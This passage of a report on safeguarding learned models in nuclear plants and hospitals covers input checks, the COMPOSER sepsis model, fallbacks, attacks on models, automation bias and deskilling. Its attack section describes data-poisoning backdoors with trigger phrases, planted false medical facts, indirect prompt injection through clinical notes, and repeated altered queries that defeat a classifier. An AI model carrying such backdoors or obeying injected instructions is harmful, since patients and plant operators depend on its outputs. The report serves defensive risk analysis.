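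*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness by testing 40 detection methods on chest X-rays, photographs of skin and images of manufactured parts. Most methods were worse at detecting a foreign mark if its colour or brightness differed from that of the object the model was trained to examine. With a model that classifies reddish skin lesions, one common method scored 31.5% higher on red ink than on black ink. The researchers recoloured marks in existing images to confirm that colour was the cause. The study did not include weld scans, but it suggests that a check on them could miss a streak that differs from a crack in colour or brightness, even if it catches a smudge that looks like one.

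An ordinary program can handle part of this. If the scan file records the scanner and the alloy, a few lines of code can reject any scan whose scanner or alloy is not on the approved list. This code would not detect a streak caused by a failing part inside an approved scanner, so a learned check would still be useful.

### COMPOSER, a sepsis model that can decline to answer

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego with a built-in input check. The check compares a patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the data resemble neither group closely enough, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no risk score. This can happen because the patient is unusual, a value is wrong, or too many measurements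 are missing.

The developers trained and tested COMPOSER on the records of 515,720 patients at two health systems. It withheld a score in about 20% of the assessments of patients without sepsis and 8% of the assessments of patients with it. Because it assessed each patient repeatedly, only about 1% of patients with sepsis never received a score in the period that mattered. At the same rate, the hypothetical sepsis alert would leave about 33 of its 3,000 sepsis patients a year without a score.

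At the second health system, COMPOSER raised 78% fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network in the emergency department and 86% fewer in intensive care. Its refusals may explain only part of the improvement, because it also differed from that network in other ways. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score. Without instructions, staff may assume that an indeterminate case is probably fine. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest separating the reasons for an indeterminate result, so that missing data, for instance, could prompt a nurse to order a blood test.

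*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) examines two emergency departments that started using COMPOSER in December 2022. The study compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the 23 months before the change with 1,152 from the five months after. Nurses received about 235 alerts a month and answered more than half by saying they would notify a doctor immediately. In the second period, 9.5% of patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted without COMPOSER, a difference of 22 deaths. Of the patients in that period, 53.4% received the full recommended treatment, compared with a predicted 48.4%.

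The estimate of lives saved depends heavily on the statistical model's prediction that deaths would have risen without COMPOSER. The death rate before COMPOSER was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance in a group of this size. The other 1.1 points come from the prediction. Some adjustment is reasonable, since the second period began in winter, when sepsis outcomes tend to be worse. But the study was not randomised, and both departments introduced COMPOSER at the same time, so there was no comparison group from the same months. The fall in deaths was statistically significant at only one department.

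Boussina and colleagues also did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. Staff had spent about six months preparing for the launch, which alone may have improved care. The results are encouraging for the programme as a whole, but they do not show how much the ability to decline contributed.

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of COMPOSER, in which a language model searches the doctors' and nurses' notes when COMPOSER's score falls in an uncertain middle range. In 754 emergency visits, sensitivity stayed at 71%, while the share of alerts that were correct rose from 25% to 58%. This is a useful kind of diversity because the notes contain information that the measurements lack. The language model cannot help a patient whose first score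 is very low, because it never runs in those cases. The researchers did not report whether patients did better.

### A fallback that works

Whenever a guard rejects the model's output, another method has to replace it. An insulin pump can return to a preset dose rate. A hospital can use a simple score that adds points for abnormal vital signs, which a nurse can calculate on paper if the computers are down. At the site with the weld reader, inspectors can read every scan unaided, but only if the licensee still employs enough of them and the maintenance schedule allows enough time.

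Staff also need to know when the model stops working. If the hypothetical sepsis alert crashed, no warnings would appear, just as on a quiet night. During a 12-hour outage, the hospitals would see about four new cases of sepsis. A conventional timer could raise an alarm if the model produced no score for, say, two hours.

The hospitals should test the fallback by switching the alert off with extra staff present. They could measure how long people take to notice that it is off and how many patients with sepsis the simple score identifies. The result would also depend on whether nurses could still recognise sepsis themselves.

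### Failures that nobody can specify

A guard can only stop a failure that it can detect. Detecting an unsafe valve position is manageable because engineers can write down which positions are unsafe at which pressures. A missed diagnosis is much harder to detect, because a rule that caught every case of sepsis the model had missed would itself be an excellent sepsis detector, and the hospital could use it instead of the model. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC accept that conventional technology may be unable to intervene effectively in some uses of AI.

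Bloomfield and Rushby identify the same difficulty in self-driving cars. A program can check whether a planned turn would hit any of the pedestrians the car has detected, but if the car has missed one, the check will miss that pedestrian too because it uses the same data. A simple emergency brake avoids this problem because it reacts to any obstacle ahead, but it acts late and abruptly and doesn't prevent every kind of collision.

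Simple medical rules have a similar weakness. The hospitals could call a doctor to any patient with very low blood pressure, whatever the sepsis alert's score. If this rule found half of the 600 patients a year whom the alert misses, it would find those 300 only once they were seriously ill, and it would still miss the other 300.

One answer is to change the job so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a driverless shuttle bus could run on its own fenced track, where it would not need to recognise pedestrians. The hospitals cannot exclude unusual patients, but they can ensure that a low score never cancels a check. Nurses who examine every patient on their normal rounds can notice that someone looks ill without having a rule for it.

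## Protecting the model and its data from attack

The failures described so far were all accidents. An attacker could choose which crack the hypothetical weld reader misses and which night the hypothetical sepsis alert crashes. They could also tamper with either model months earlier so that it fails at a moment of their choosing.

### What an attacker could do

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, classifies them by the type of AI, the stage of the attack, and the attacker's aims, access and knowledge. During training, an attacker may control some of the data, the labels, the code or the model's parameters. Once the model is in use, the attacker may alter its inputs or send it many queries. An attacker may aim to disable a predictive model, make it give wrong answers, or extract private information.

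Someone could poison the weld reader's training data by relabelling scans of one kind of crack as sound metal, and the model would learn to ignore such cracks. In a backdoor attack, the model learns from poisoned data to give a wrong answer only when a trigger is present, such as a small mark in the corner of a scan. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests will probably not reveal the backdoor.

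Attackers can also alter the model's inputs without changing the model itself. In experiments, small changes to stop signs made image classifiers label them as speed-limit signs. Similarly, a few false laboratory values could keep the sepsis alert's score low for a very sick patient.

A supplier can pass on a problem without knowing it, because many developers start from a model that somebody else trained, and its weights are hard to check. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an older experiment in which researchers planted false medical facts in a language model by changing 1.1% of its weights. They tested the method on 1,025 such facts. The model did as well as before on other medical tasks, so a hospital that downloaded it and gave it a general medical exam would have found nothing wrong.

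A model trained on patients' records can give thieves another way to reach them. Cryptography can protect the records during training, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that people who query the finished model may still be able to infer who was in the data or what the records contained. Plants have a similar concern. Pressure and temperature readings can reveal how a site operates, and a model trained on them may retain traces of them for longer than the plant would have kept them, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the principles with eight agencies from the US and six other countries. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.

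Language models receive their instructions and the documents they work on as one stream of text, so a sentence hidden in a document can act as an instruction. This attack, called indirect prompt injection in the NIST taxonomy, can cause wrong answers, leaks or an outage. The later version of the sepsis model COMPOSER uses a language model to search doctors' notes, and a hospital that uses such a system has to plan for a note or referral letter that contains hidden instructions. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that both altered prompts and poisoned training examples can change the advice that medical language models give.

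AI systems run on ordinary computers with ordinary weaknesses, so an attacker may not need techniques specific to machine learning. For example, somebody with a stolen password could switch off a hospital's sepsis alert.

### When someone chooses the worst input

The licensee wanted the weld reader to miss no more than 1 flaw in 10, and 29 straight detections were enough to support that. Suppose an attacker wants one particular flawed weld to pass, and can run altered copies of its scan through the model. If each copy has a 1 in 10 chance of getting through, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n copies does is:

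P(success) = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

After 29 copies, the attacker has a 95% chance of beating the model. The engineers needed the same number of tests to show that the model was good enough.

A model that misses fewer flaws only delays the attacker. If the model missed 1 flaw in 10,000, an attacker would need to try 29,956 altered copies of a scan for a 95% chance of getting one past it, which would take a little over eight hours at one scan a second. The engineers had too few flawed welds to run that many tests, but an attacker can make all the copies from a scan of one flawed weld. Someone who also knows the model's internal numbers can often calculate which changes will work and needs far fewer attempts.

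Multiplying the failure rates of separate layers gives the wrong result for the same reason. The earlier estimate of one dangerous reactor failure in about 1,000 years assumed that no single cause makes both the model and the shutdown system fail. An attacker who had already disabled the shutdown system could make the model fail while it was still disabled. Similarly, an attacker who wanted both the weld reader and its inspector to miss a crack would choose one that both find hard to detect.

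Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine learning algorithms have no security proofs comparable to those in cryptography, where some methods can be proved secure under stated conditions. People adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new kind of attack may defeat them.

A security argument has to start from what an attacker could reach and change, since the model's average error rate is little help. Testers often assume the worst case, in which the attacker knows the model's design, settings and training data. Simple protections around the model hold up much better under this assumption. A fixed limit on a valve works equally well against a bug and an intruder, provided the intruder cannot alter the limit or falsify the sensor it depends on. Similarly, an inspection robot's safety wrapper has been proved to ignore every command in its restricted modes, including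 malicious ones.

### Two experiments with poisoned training data

Language models learn partly from web pages, which anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of its training text, which would be impractical for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

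Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging in size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack counted as a success if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

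The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a particular job. Here the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly affected the attack. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes probably cannot rely on many good records to dilute a few bad ones.

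Alber and colleagues published a study of medical misinformation in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to NYU Langone, the health system behind the study, they simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, by adding false medical material written by an AI. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of harmful output. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* puts the rise in harmful answers at 4.8%. That figure comes from adversarial prompts, so it is not an estimate of harm to ordinary users. More worryingly, standard medical benchmarks failed to distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones.

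The team also built a screen that checks a model's output against a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation it caught 91.9% of the harmful content, but an attacker who had studied the database might get more through.

Neither study shows that anyone has poisoned a model in actual use. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and they describe earlier evidence as inconclusive. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The behaviours they planted were also simple, and 13 billion parameters is small for a current model. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into a training set at all, and that defenders have the advantage of inspecting the data after the attacker has committed to it. *Data Poisoning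 Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* takes all its success rates from controlled laboratory experiments.

The result on document counts may not carry over to the weld reader, which is a different kind of model and would learn from scans that a few known organisations supply. An outsider could not poison it by publishing a web page. But its training set is small, and if it contained only 40 examples of one kind of crack, an insider could hide that kind completely by relabelling them all.

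### Provenance, access and separation

Defence starts before training, with a record of where each piece of data and software came from. This is hard to do well for language models. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* says that having medical experts screen all the training text is impractical and far too expensive. The weld reader's developers, however, could have a second inspector recheck every flawed scan. They could also store a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, which would no longer match if anyone altered the file.

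CISA advises plant owners who buy AI products to ask for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, and to find out where the supplier hosts its models. It also wants suppliers to tell customers about any signs they discover that the AI can give improper advice. The list of components is useful when one turns out to be faulty, but it would not reveal that somebody had changed 1.1% of a model's numbers before the supplier obtained the model.

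Access control limits who can view or change the data and the model, and who can query the model. Limiting queries matters more for learned models than for most software, because an attacker who cannot query the weld reader cannot try out 29 altered scans on it. Theft of the model is therefore also a safety problem, because the thief can test altered scans on the copy without limit. CISA recommends giving the AI its own identity in the system's logs, distinct from those of people and other machines, so that investigators can trace what it did.

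Separating networks keeps an intruder who gets into one system from reaching the others. CISA prefers designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no standing connection back in. Some industrial products now have built-in AI that needs the internet, so CISA suggests asking whether they can work without an internet connection and having a way to turn off the AI features.

A one-way link would stop an intruder from using a maintenance model to reach the reactor's controls, but it would not protect against a model that somebody had poisoned before delivery. The weld reader will also need updates and new training data, and each delivery needs the same checks as the first.

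### Telling an attack from a fault at a research reactor

Some attacks will get past these barriers, so operators also monitor for unusual behaviour, but an attack can resemble a breakdown. *Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization* (Dahm, Vasili and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from American power plants. In 2003 a computer worm flooded a network at Davis-Besse and left a safety display unavailable for five hours. In 2006 faulty equipment at Browns Ferry caused excessive network traffic, which led operators to shut the reactor down by hand.

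Dahm and colleagues tried to separate such cases with machine learning at PUR-1, Purdue University's research reactor, in an NRC-sponsored project. They recorded 67 signals from the reactor, such as neutron counts, and 11 from its computers and network. They collected the normal data between August 2022 and June 2023. These data include 13.4 million reactor readings, or about 56 hours at one reading per signal per second.

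In one scenario, an operator presses the button that shuts down the reactor and nothing happens, because of either a malfunction or an attack. In some versions, the attacker also falsifies up to three readings to hide the problem, or floods the network with traffic. The heaviest flood raised traffic from about 30 data packets a second to 24,000.

The researchers used three classifiers together. The first used the reactor's signals to classify its state as normal or abnormal, the second used network data to detect network floods, and the third classified abnormal states by whether they involved falsified readings or had some other cause. All three were random forests, which combine the votes of many simple decision trees. The researchers tested them on 20-second samples of data, first with the kinds of event used in training and then with falsified readings from two other instruments during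 a network flood.

| Classifier | Events of the kinds in the training data | Falsified readings from other instruments |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal or abnormal** | Found 1,246 of 1,252 abnormal samples, with no false alarms | Found 1,179 of 1,540, with no false alarms |
| **Network flood or none** | Found all 355 floods, with no false alarms | Found all 557, with no false alarms |
| **Falsified readings or another cause** | Classified all 1,240 samples correctly | Labelled all 7,522 samples as falsified, although 5,981 were not |

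The results in the first column are nearly perfect, but the second column matters more because a real attacker is unlikely to use an attack from the training data. On attacks absent from that data, the first classifier missed nearly a quarter of the abnormal samples. The last classifier gave the same answer every time, so it could not distinguish falsified readings from anything else. Flood detection still worked well, which is not very surprising because floods increased traffic at least 29-fold.

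Even the good results may overstate how well the system works. Dahm and colleagues edited recordings of normal operation rather than disabling the shutdown function. They changed the button's signal every 20 seconds over 26 minutes, then copied in other normal readings to imitate the falsified ones. A classifier may have learned to recognise these edits. The samples also started one second apart, so neighbouring samples shared 19 of their 20 seconds. If neighbouring samples were split between the training and test data, the test was easier than it appears.

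The absence of false alarms in 37,560 normal samples is also limited evidence. If the samples were independent, it rules out only false alarm rates above about 1 in 12,500, at 95% confidence. A monitor that checks one sample a second checks 86,400 a day, so the result is compatible with up to about seven false alarms daily. Real attacks on a reactor are very rare, and operators who got an alarm every few hours would soon stop believing it.

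The researchers assumed that the attacker could not reach the reactor's field sensors or the classifiers. This was reasonable for a first experiment, but it leaves out an attacker who has a copy of the classifiers and could adjust the false readings until the classifiers accepted them.

PUR-1 also differs from a power plant. It produces at most 10 kilowatts of heat, while a large power reactor produces around 3,000 megawatts. According to a related study, *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025), PUR-1 is the only reactor in the United States with fully digital instrumentation and control. Most American plants could not supply the same data without new equipment, although new designs might. The paper also notes that most nuclear research of this kind uses simulated data with almost no noise or gaps. The experiment is a step forward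 because PUR-1's readings had both. It supports using such classifiers to help a person investigate, but not yet letting the classifiers decide whether a plant is under attack.

### Responding to an attack

CISA recommends that plants add attacks on AI and AI failures to their existing emergency plans. These plans should state how staff can bypass or replace the model, and when the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Staff also need a record of the system's last known good state so they can restore it.

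It may be difficult to find a clean version of a poisoned model to restore. If someone altered the weld reader's training labels in March and the licensee noticed in November, every backup made after the next retraining would contain the damage. The licensee would have to identify the altered scans, retrain the model without them, and reinspect any welds that the damaged version had passed. Without good records of where the data came from, it might have to discard the whole training set. The need to install a repair urgently can also conflict with the need to retest the model.

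Drawing on a workshop of 20 technical experts, Lackner and Zarka (2026), in *Balancing Innovation and Nuclear Security for AI and IoT Technologies*, consider it unrealistic to try to prevent every attack on a highly digital nuclear site. They would put more effort into ensuring that digital systems cannot affect fundamental safety functions, and into returning the plant quickly to stable operation. This approach suits learned models, because their own defences are not guaranteed to work. Hospitals have fewer ways to keep a model away from critical functions, so they depend more on staff who can care for patients while the computers are down.

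### Who has to do what

| | Who acts | Force | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US rule 10 CFR 73.54, with Regulatory Guide 5.71** | The licensee | The rule is binding, and the guide explains how to comply | Protect the plant's digital systems from cyberattack. Sort them into five security levels, and let data flow only outwards from the top two |
| **IAEA computer security guidance** | Countries and their nuclear operators | Advisory | Use five security levels, and let no data into the most protected. Have intrusion detection at every level |
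| **Section 524B of the US law on medical devices** | The maker of a device that can connect to the internet | Binding | Give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity, and plan for weaknesses found after sale |
| **CISA's principles** | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure | Voluntary | Question suppliers, restrict access and connections, monitor the AI, and keep a way to run without it |

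The nuclear entries follow the summary by Dahm and colleagues, who cite the 2009 rule, the 2010 edition of the guide and IAEA documents from 2011. Level 4 is the most protected in the American guide, but level 1 is the most protected in the IAEA's, so a supplier that works in several countries could easily confuse the two sets of levels.

Of the four documents, only CISA's principles were written with AI in mind, and they are voluntary. They state that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The isolation rules in the older nuclear documents partly have the same effect. A model that needs a steady supply of outside data cannot run at a level that accepts none, so these rules keep many learned models, however accurate, away from the most important systems.

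For the weld reader, the licensee would be responsible for both the model and the network around it. Responsibility for the sepsis alert is more divided, because section 524B applies to the maker while the hospital runs the network. If the hospital retrains the alert on its own patients' records, as Epic now advises for its sepsis model, the maker cannot vouch for records it has never seen. The hospital would have to protect those records from tampering, although section 524B does not require it to.

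## Keeping people able to catch errors and work without the model

When a regulator or hospital board asks what happens if a learned model is wrong, people often answer that a human, such as an inspector or a nurse, reviews every output. They assume that the reviewer will notice a wrong output, and they tend to assume that the reviewer could do the whole job alone if a fault or an attack made the model unavailable.

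### Accepting a wrong output

Automation bias has been a known problem in aviation for decades, and much of the evidence about AI now comes from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, giving the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

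The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, and no hospital would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of such studies, concludes that the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible, but not how large the effect is in routine screening.

A model can also mislead a reviewer by flagging nothing, which is the more dangerous case for welds. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers as they read 60 mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas. In the 14 cases where the AI missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI, and their eyes settled on fewer points per second.

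Nearly half of the cases contained an AI error, far more than in real screening. Everyone also read unaided first, so the order may have affected the results. But the drop is large. Suppose the weld reader misses 1 flaw in 10, and the inspector normally finds 90% of those. If the inspector found only 58% of them, the same 32-point drop, a flaw would get past both about every five years instead of every 20.

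AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers advise AI makers to reduce missed cancers without adding marks, because readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. Lowering the model's threshold adds marks, so a maker would need a better model to do both.

An AI tool can both help and mislead the same people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) gave nine radiologists 20 brain scans, half of which had at least one false AI mark. The three least experienced readers found 69% of the real aneurysms unaided and all of them with the AI. But with the AI, they rated only 23% of the falsely marked spots as certainly normal, down from 63% without it. The false marks did not significantly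 affect the very experienced readers.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people reading X-rays, found that accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. At those rates, the AI would help on average if it was right more than about a quarter of the time. A hospital could therefore measure an overall improvement while its staff kept accepting the model's mistakes.

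Training in AI does not reliably prevent people from following a model's errors. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of such training, reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them advice with planted errors. There was no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the effect. People can also follow a model's error when they have judged the case correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists saw wrong risk estimates for breast scans. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI.

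Experiments with planted errors may exaggerate the problem, because participants have no patient to worry about. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 randomised trial in real clinics, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors with and without the chatbot's help. This is good evidence that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot, but it does not show whether they would have caught a serious mistake.

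### Ignoring a right output

People also reject good advice. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model that is now several generations old. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or they may have asked poor questions, but the trial did not measure which.

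Alert fatigue is a more ordinary reason. Staff who get many false alarms start to dismiss all alarms quickly, including the true ones. Most alerts from both the original Epic sepsis model and the invented sepsis alert are false.

Legal and social pressure can discourage people from overruling a model. Two of the radiologists in the study by Kim and colleagues said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. Another said radiologists have to justify disagreeing with the AI to the referring doctors. Busy reviewers will tend to agree with the AI if only disagreement needs an explanation.

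### Do people lose the skill?

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the study most often cited as evidence of skill loss. Four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks polyps during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

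Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without the AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the AI, the rate was 25.3%, higher than without it in the same months but no higher than before they had it. Trials that compare doctors with and without AI over the same period may therefore overstate its benefit if the doctors without it have become worse at finding adenomas.

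The study was observational, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 over the same period. Poland had suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests the heavier workload could explain the fall. He doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

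*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
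|---|---|---|---|
| **Six experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Seven less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods. This is reassuring, but the experienced doctors' result is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period.

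Both studies can be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after the AI is removed. A sudden outage is more like the Polish case, because it affects people who were relying on the model the day before. If the effect is a temporary habit, the risk is highest in the first days of an outage.

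Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, argue that moving attention from one task to another, though not harmful in itself, becomes unsafe when an institution fails to preserve the skills it needs if the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses. It seems right to treat it that way, but practising without the AI takes little enough effort to be justified on this evidence.

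Evidence from nuclear plants is thinner. In a 2020 paper in *Human Factors*, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported an experiment with professional operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator. It did not show the trade-off suggested by laboratory studies, in which more automation improves routine work but leaves people worse at coping when it fails. Trained crews in a familiar control room may cope better than volunteers in a laboratory, but the experiment used conventional automation, whose behaviour operators can learn. Verma and Williams warn that AI could erode the skills of regulators and researchers as well as operators, but they do not measure this.

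### Handing over control

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe two ways in which trust can go wrong. Operators may second-guess everything an AI system does, or they may trust it so completely that they stop monitoring it and are no longer an effective backup. The regulators list questions that a plant should answer while developing the system. For the two invented cases, the answers might be:

| Question | Weld reader | Sepsis alert |
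|---|---|---|
| **What must people know about the system?** | Which alloys and scanners it covers, and which flaws it tends to miss | Which patients it does not cover, and that no alert does not mean no sepsis |
| **How do people monitor it, and how does it monitor itself?** | Inspectors read some scans before seeing its marks, and software checks the scan settings | Doctors review missed cases every week, and a timer checks that scores keep arriving |
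| **How does anyone notice that a person must step in?** | An inspector finds a clear flaw that it did not flag | The timer sounds, or a nurse finds a very sick patient with a low score |
| **How does the person take over?** | Inspectors reread the unflagged scans, starting with the riskiest welds | The nurse in charge starts manual scoring on every ward |
| **When does the model return?** | After engineers find the cause and retest it | After staff recheck the patients admitted during the gap |

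Handover is hardest when the model controls equipment, because the person has limited time to act. Suppose a failing model would let a reactor's cooling reach a safety limit in ten minutes. If an alarm sounds after four minutes, and the operator needs three to work out the state of the plant and two to act, then one minute is left. An operator who has not controlled the cooling by hand for a year could easily use up that minute. The regulators suggest displays that show how uncertain the AI is and alarms for questionable performance, which would give the operator more time.

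Returning control to the model can be just as risky. The operator may have changed settings that the model does not take into account, or the original fault may still be there. If the model resumes as soon as its readings look normal, control could pass back and forth several times without anyone understanding why. It is safer for a named person to decide when to return control.

The regulators also advise plants to consider a minimum level of qualification for jobs that AI supports. They add that training may have to change when the model changes. If an update makes the weld reader better at finding shallow cracks but worse at finding deep ones, it changes what the inspector should look for, even if the model's average sensitivity stays the same.

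### Losing a digital service

Hospitals can lose a service without warning. On 3 June 2024, criminals used ransomware to lock the computers of Synnovis, which runs laboratories for several London hospitals. The hospitals could no longer match patients' blood as quickly as usual, so they used more type O blood, which most people can safely receive. The national blood service had to appeal for type O donors.

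The two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England. In June 2025 one of them, King's College Hospital, confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors.

Synnovis is a laboratory service, not an AI model, but the invented sepsis alert depends on such a service. If the laboratory stopped, the alert and the doctors who were supposed to manage without it would lose their blood results at the same time. The backup therefore has to work from measurements that nurses can take at the bedside. Even a good backup may last only a limited time. The type O blood was a good substitute, but so many patients needed it that it began to run short.

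A hospital therefore needs to know how long each substitute will last. Suppose nurses can double their rounds for three days if managers cancel leave and planned operations. On the fourth day, the hospital would have to admit fewer patients or accept later diagnoses. A plant usually has more time with the weld reader, since the reactor can stay shut down. The cost of the delay limits that time and puts pressure on the licensee to keep using a model it no longer trusts.

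### How a working model hides a loss of skill

In the earlier example, nurses found three in four of the sepsis patients that the invented alert missed. They overlooked the other 150 a year, or one every two or three days. If the alert went down, nurses would have to find all 3,000 cases themselves, and if they still found three in four, they would overlook about two a day.

If the nurses lost practice and found only half the sepsis cases, the number overlooked with the alert working would rise to 300 a year, still less than one a day across all the hospitals. During an outage, it would be about four a day. Staff could lose a third of their ability to find sepsis without anyone noticing much difference until the alert failed.

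### A drill for each case

The hospitals could test their staff by hiding the alert's output while the model keeps running. A doctor who is not part of the ward team watches the hidden scores and steps in if the staff have not responded to a likely case within, say, 30 minutes. The rest of the drill could go as follows:

1. The hospital hides the alerts without telling the ward staff the exact time, and records how long they take to notice.
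2. The nurse in charge starts manual scoring from a printed procedure and calls in extra staff. The hospital records when every patient has a score.
3. Reviewers later count all the sepsis cases from that period, including those the hidden alert missed, and check how many the staff found in time.
4. The hospital repeats the drill at night and with blood results unavailable.

A two-day drill across all the hospitals would include only about 16 cases. If staff found 12 of them, the true detection rate could be from about 48% to 93%, so the hospitals would have to combine the results of many drills. Delays and missing equipment are much easier to detect, and one drill may be enough to find that nobody has the printed forms.

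At the nuclear site, the main problem is likely to be the schedule. Suppose a shutdown produces 600 weld scans and two inspectors can each read 20 a day unaided, so they need 15 days. With the weld-reading model, they each read 30 a day and finish in 10 days, so the licensee shortens the planned shutdown by five days. Withdrawing the model would then mean finding a third qualified inspector or keeping the reactor shut for longer.

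The licensee could withdraw the model on the first morning of a planned shutdown, without warning the inspectors. The inspectors would read the first 100 scans without it while managers tried to bring in the third inspector. The drill would show whether that person was available, still qualified and familiar with the site's scanners. Afterwards, engineers could run the model on the same 100 scans and compare its results with the inspectors' results.

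### Signs that the backup exists only on paper

Sánchez proposes that hospitals monitor how often clinicians override AI and how well they perform without it, though nobody has yet shown that these measures predict harm. For the two invented cases, the warning signs would include:

- **Staff accept or dismiss almost everything.** About two-thirds of the sepsis alerts are false, so nurses who judge them well should dismiss about that many. If they dismissed 95%, they would act on only 355 of the 7,100 alerts a year and ignore at least 2,045 of the 2,400 true ones. If they dismissed only 10%, they would be accepting nearly 4,000 false ones.
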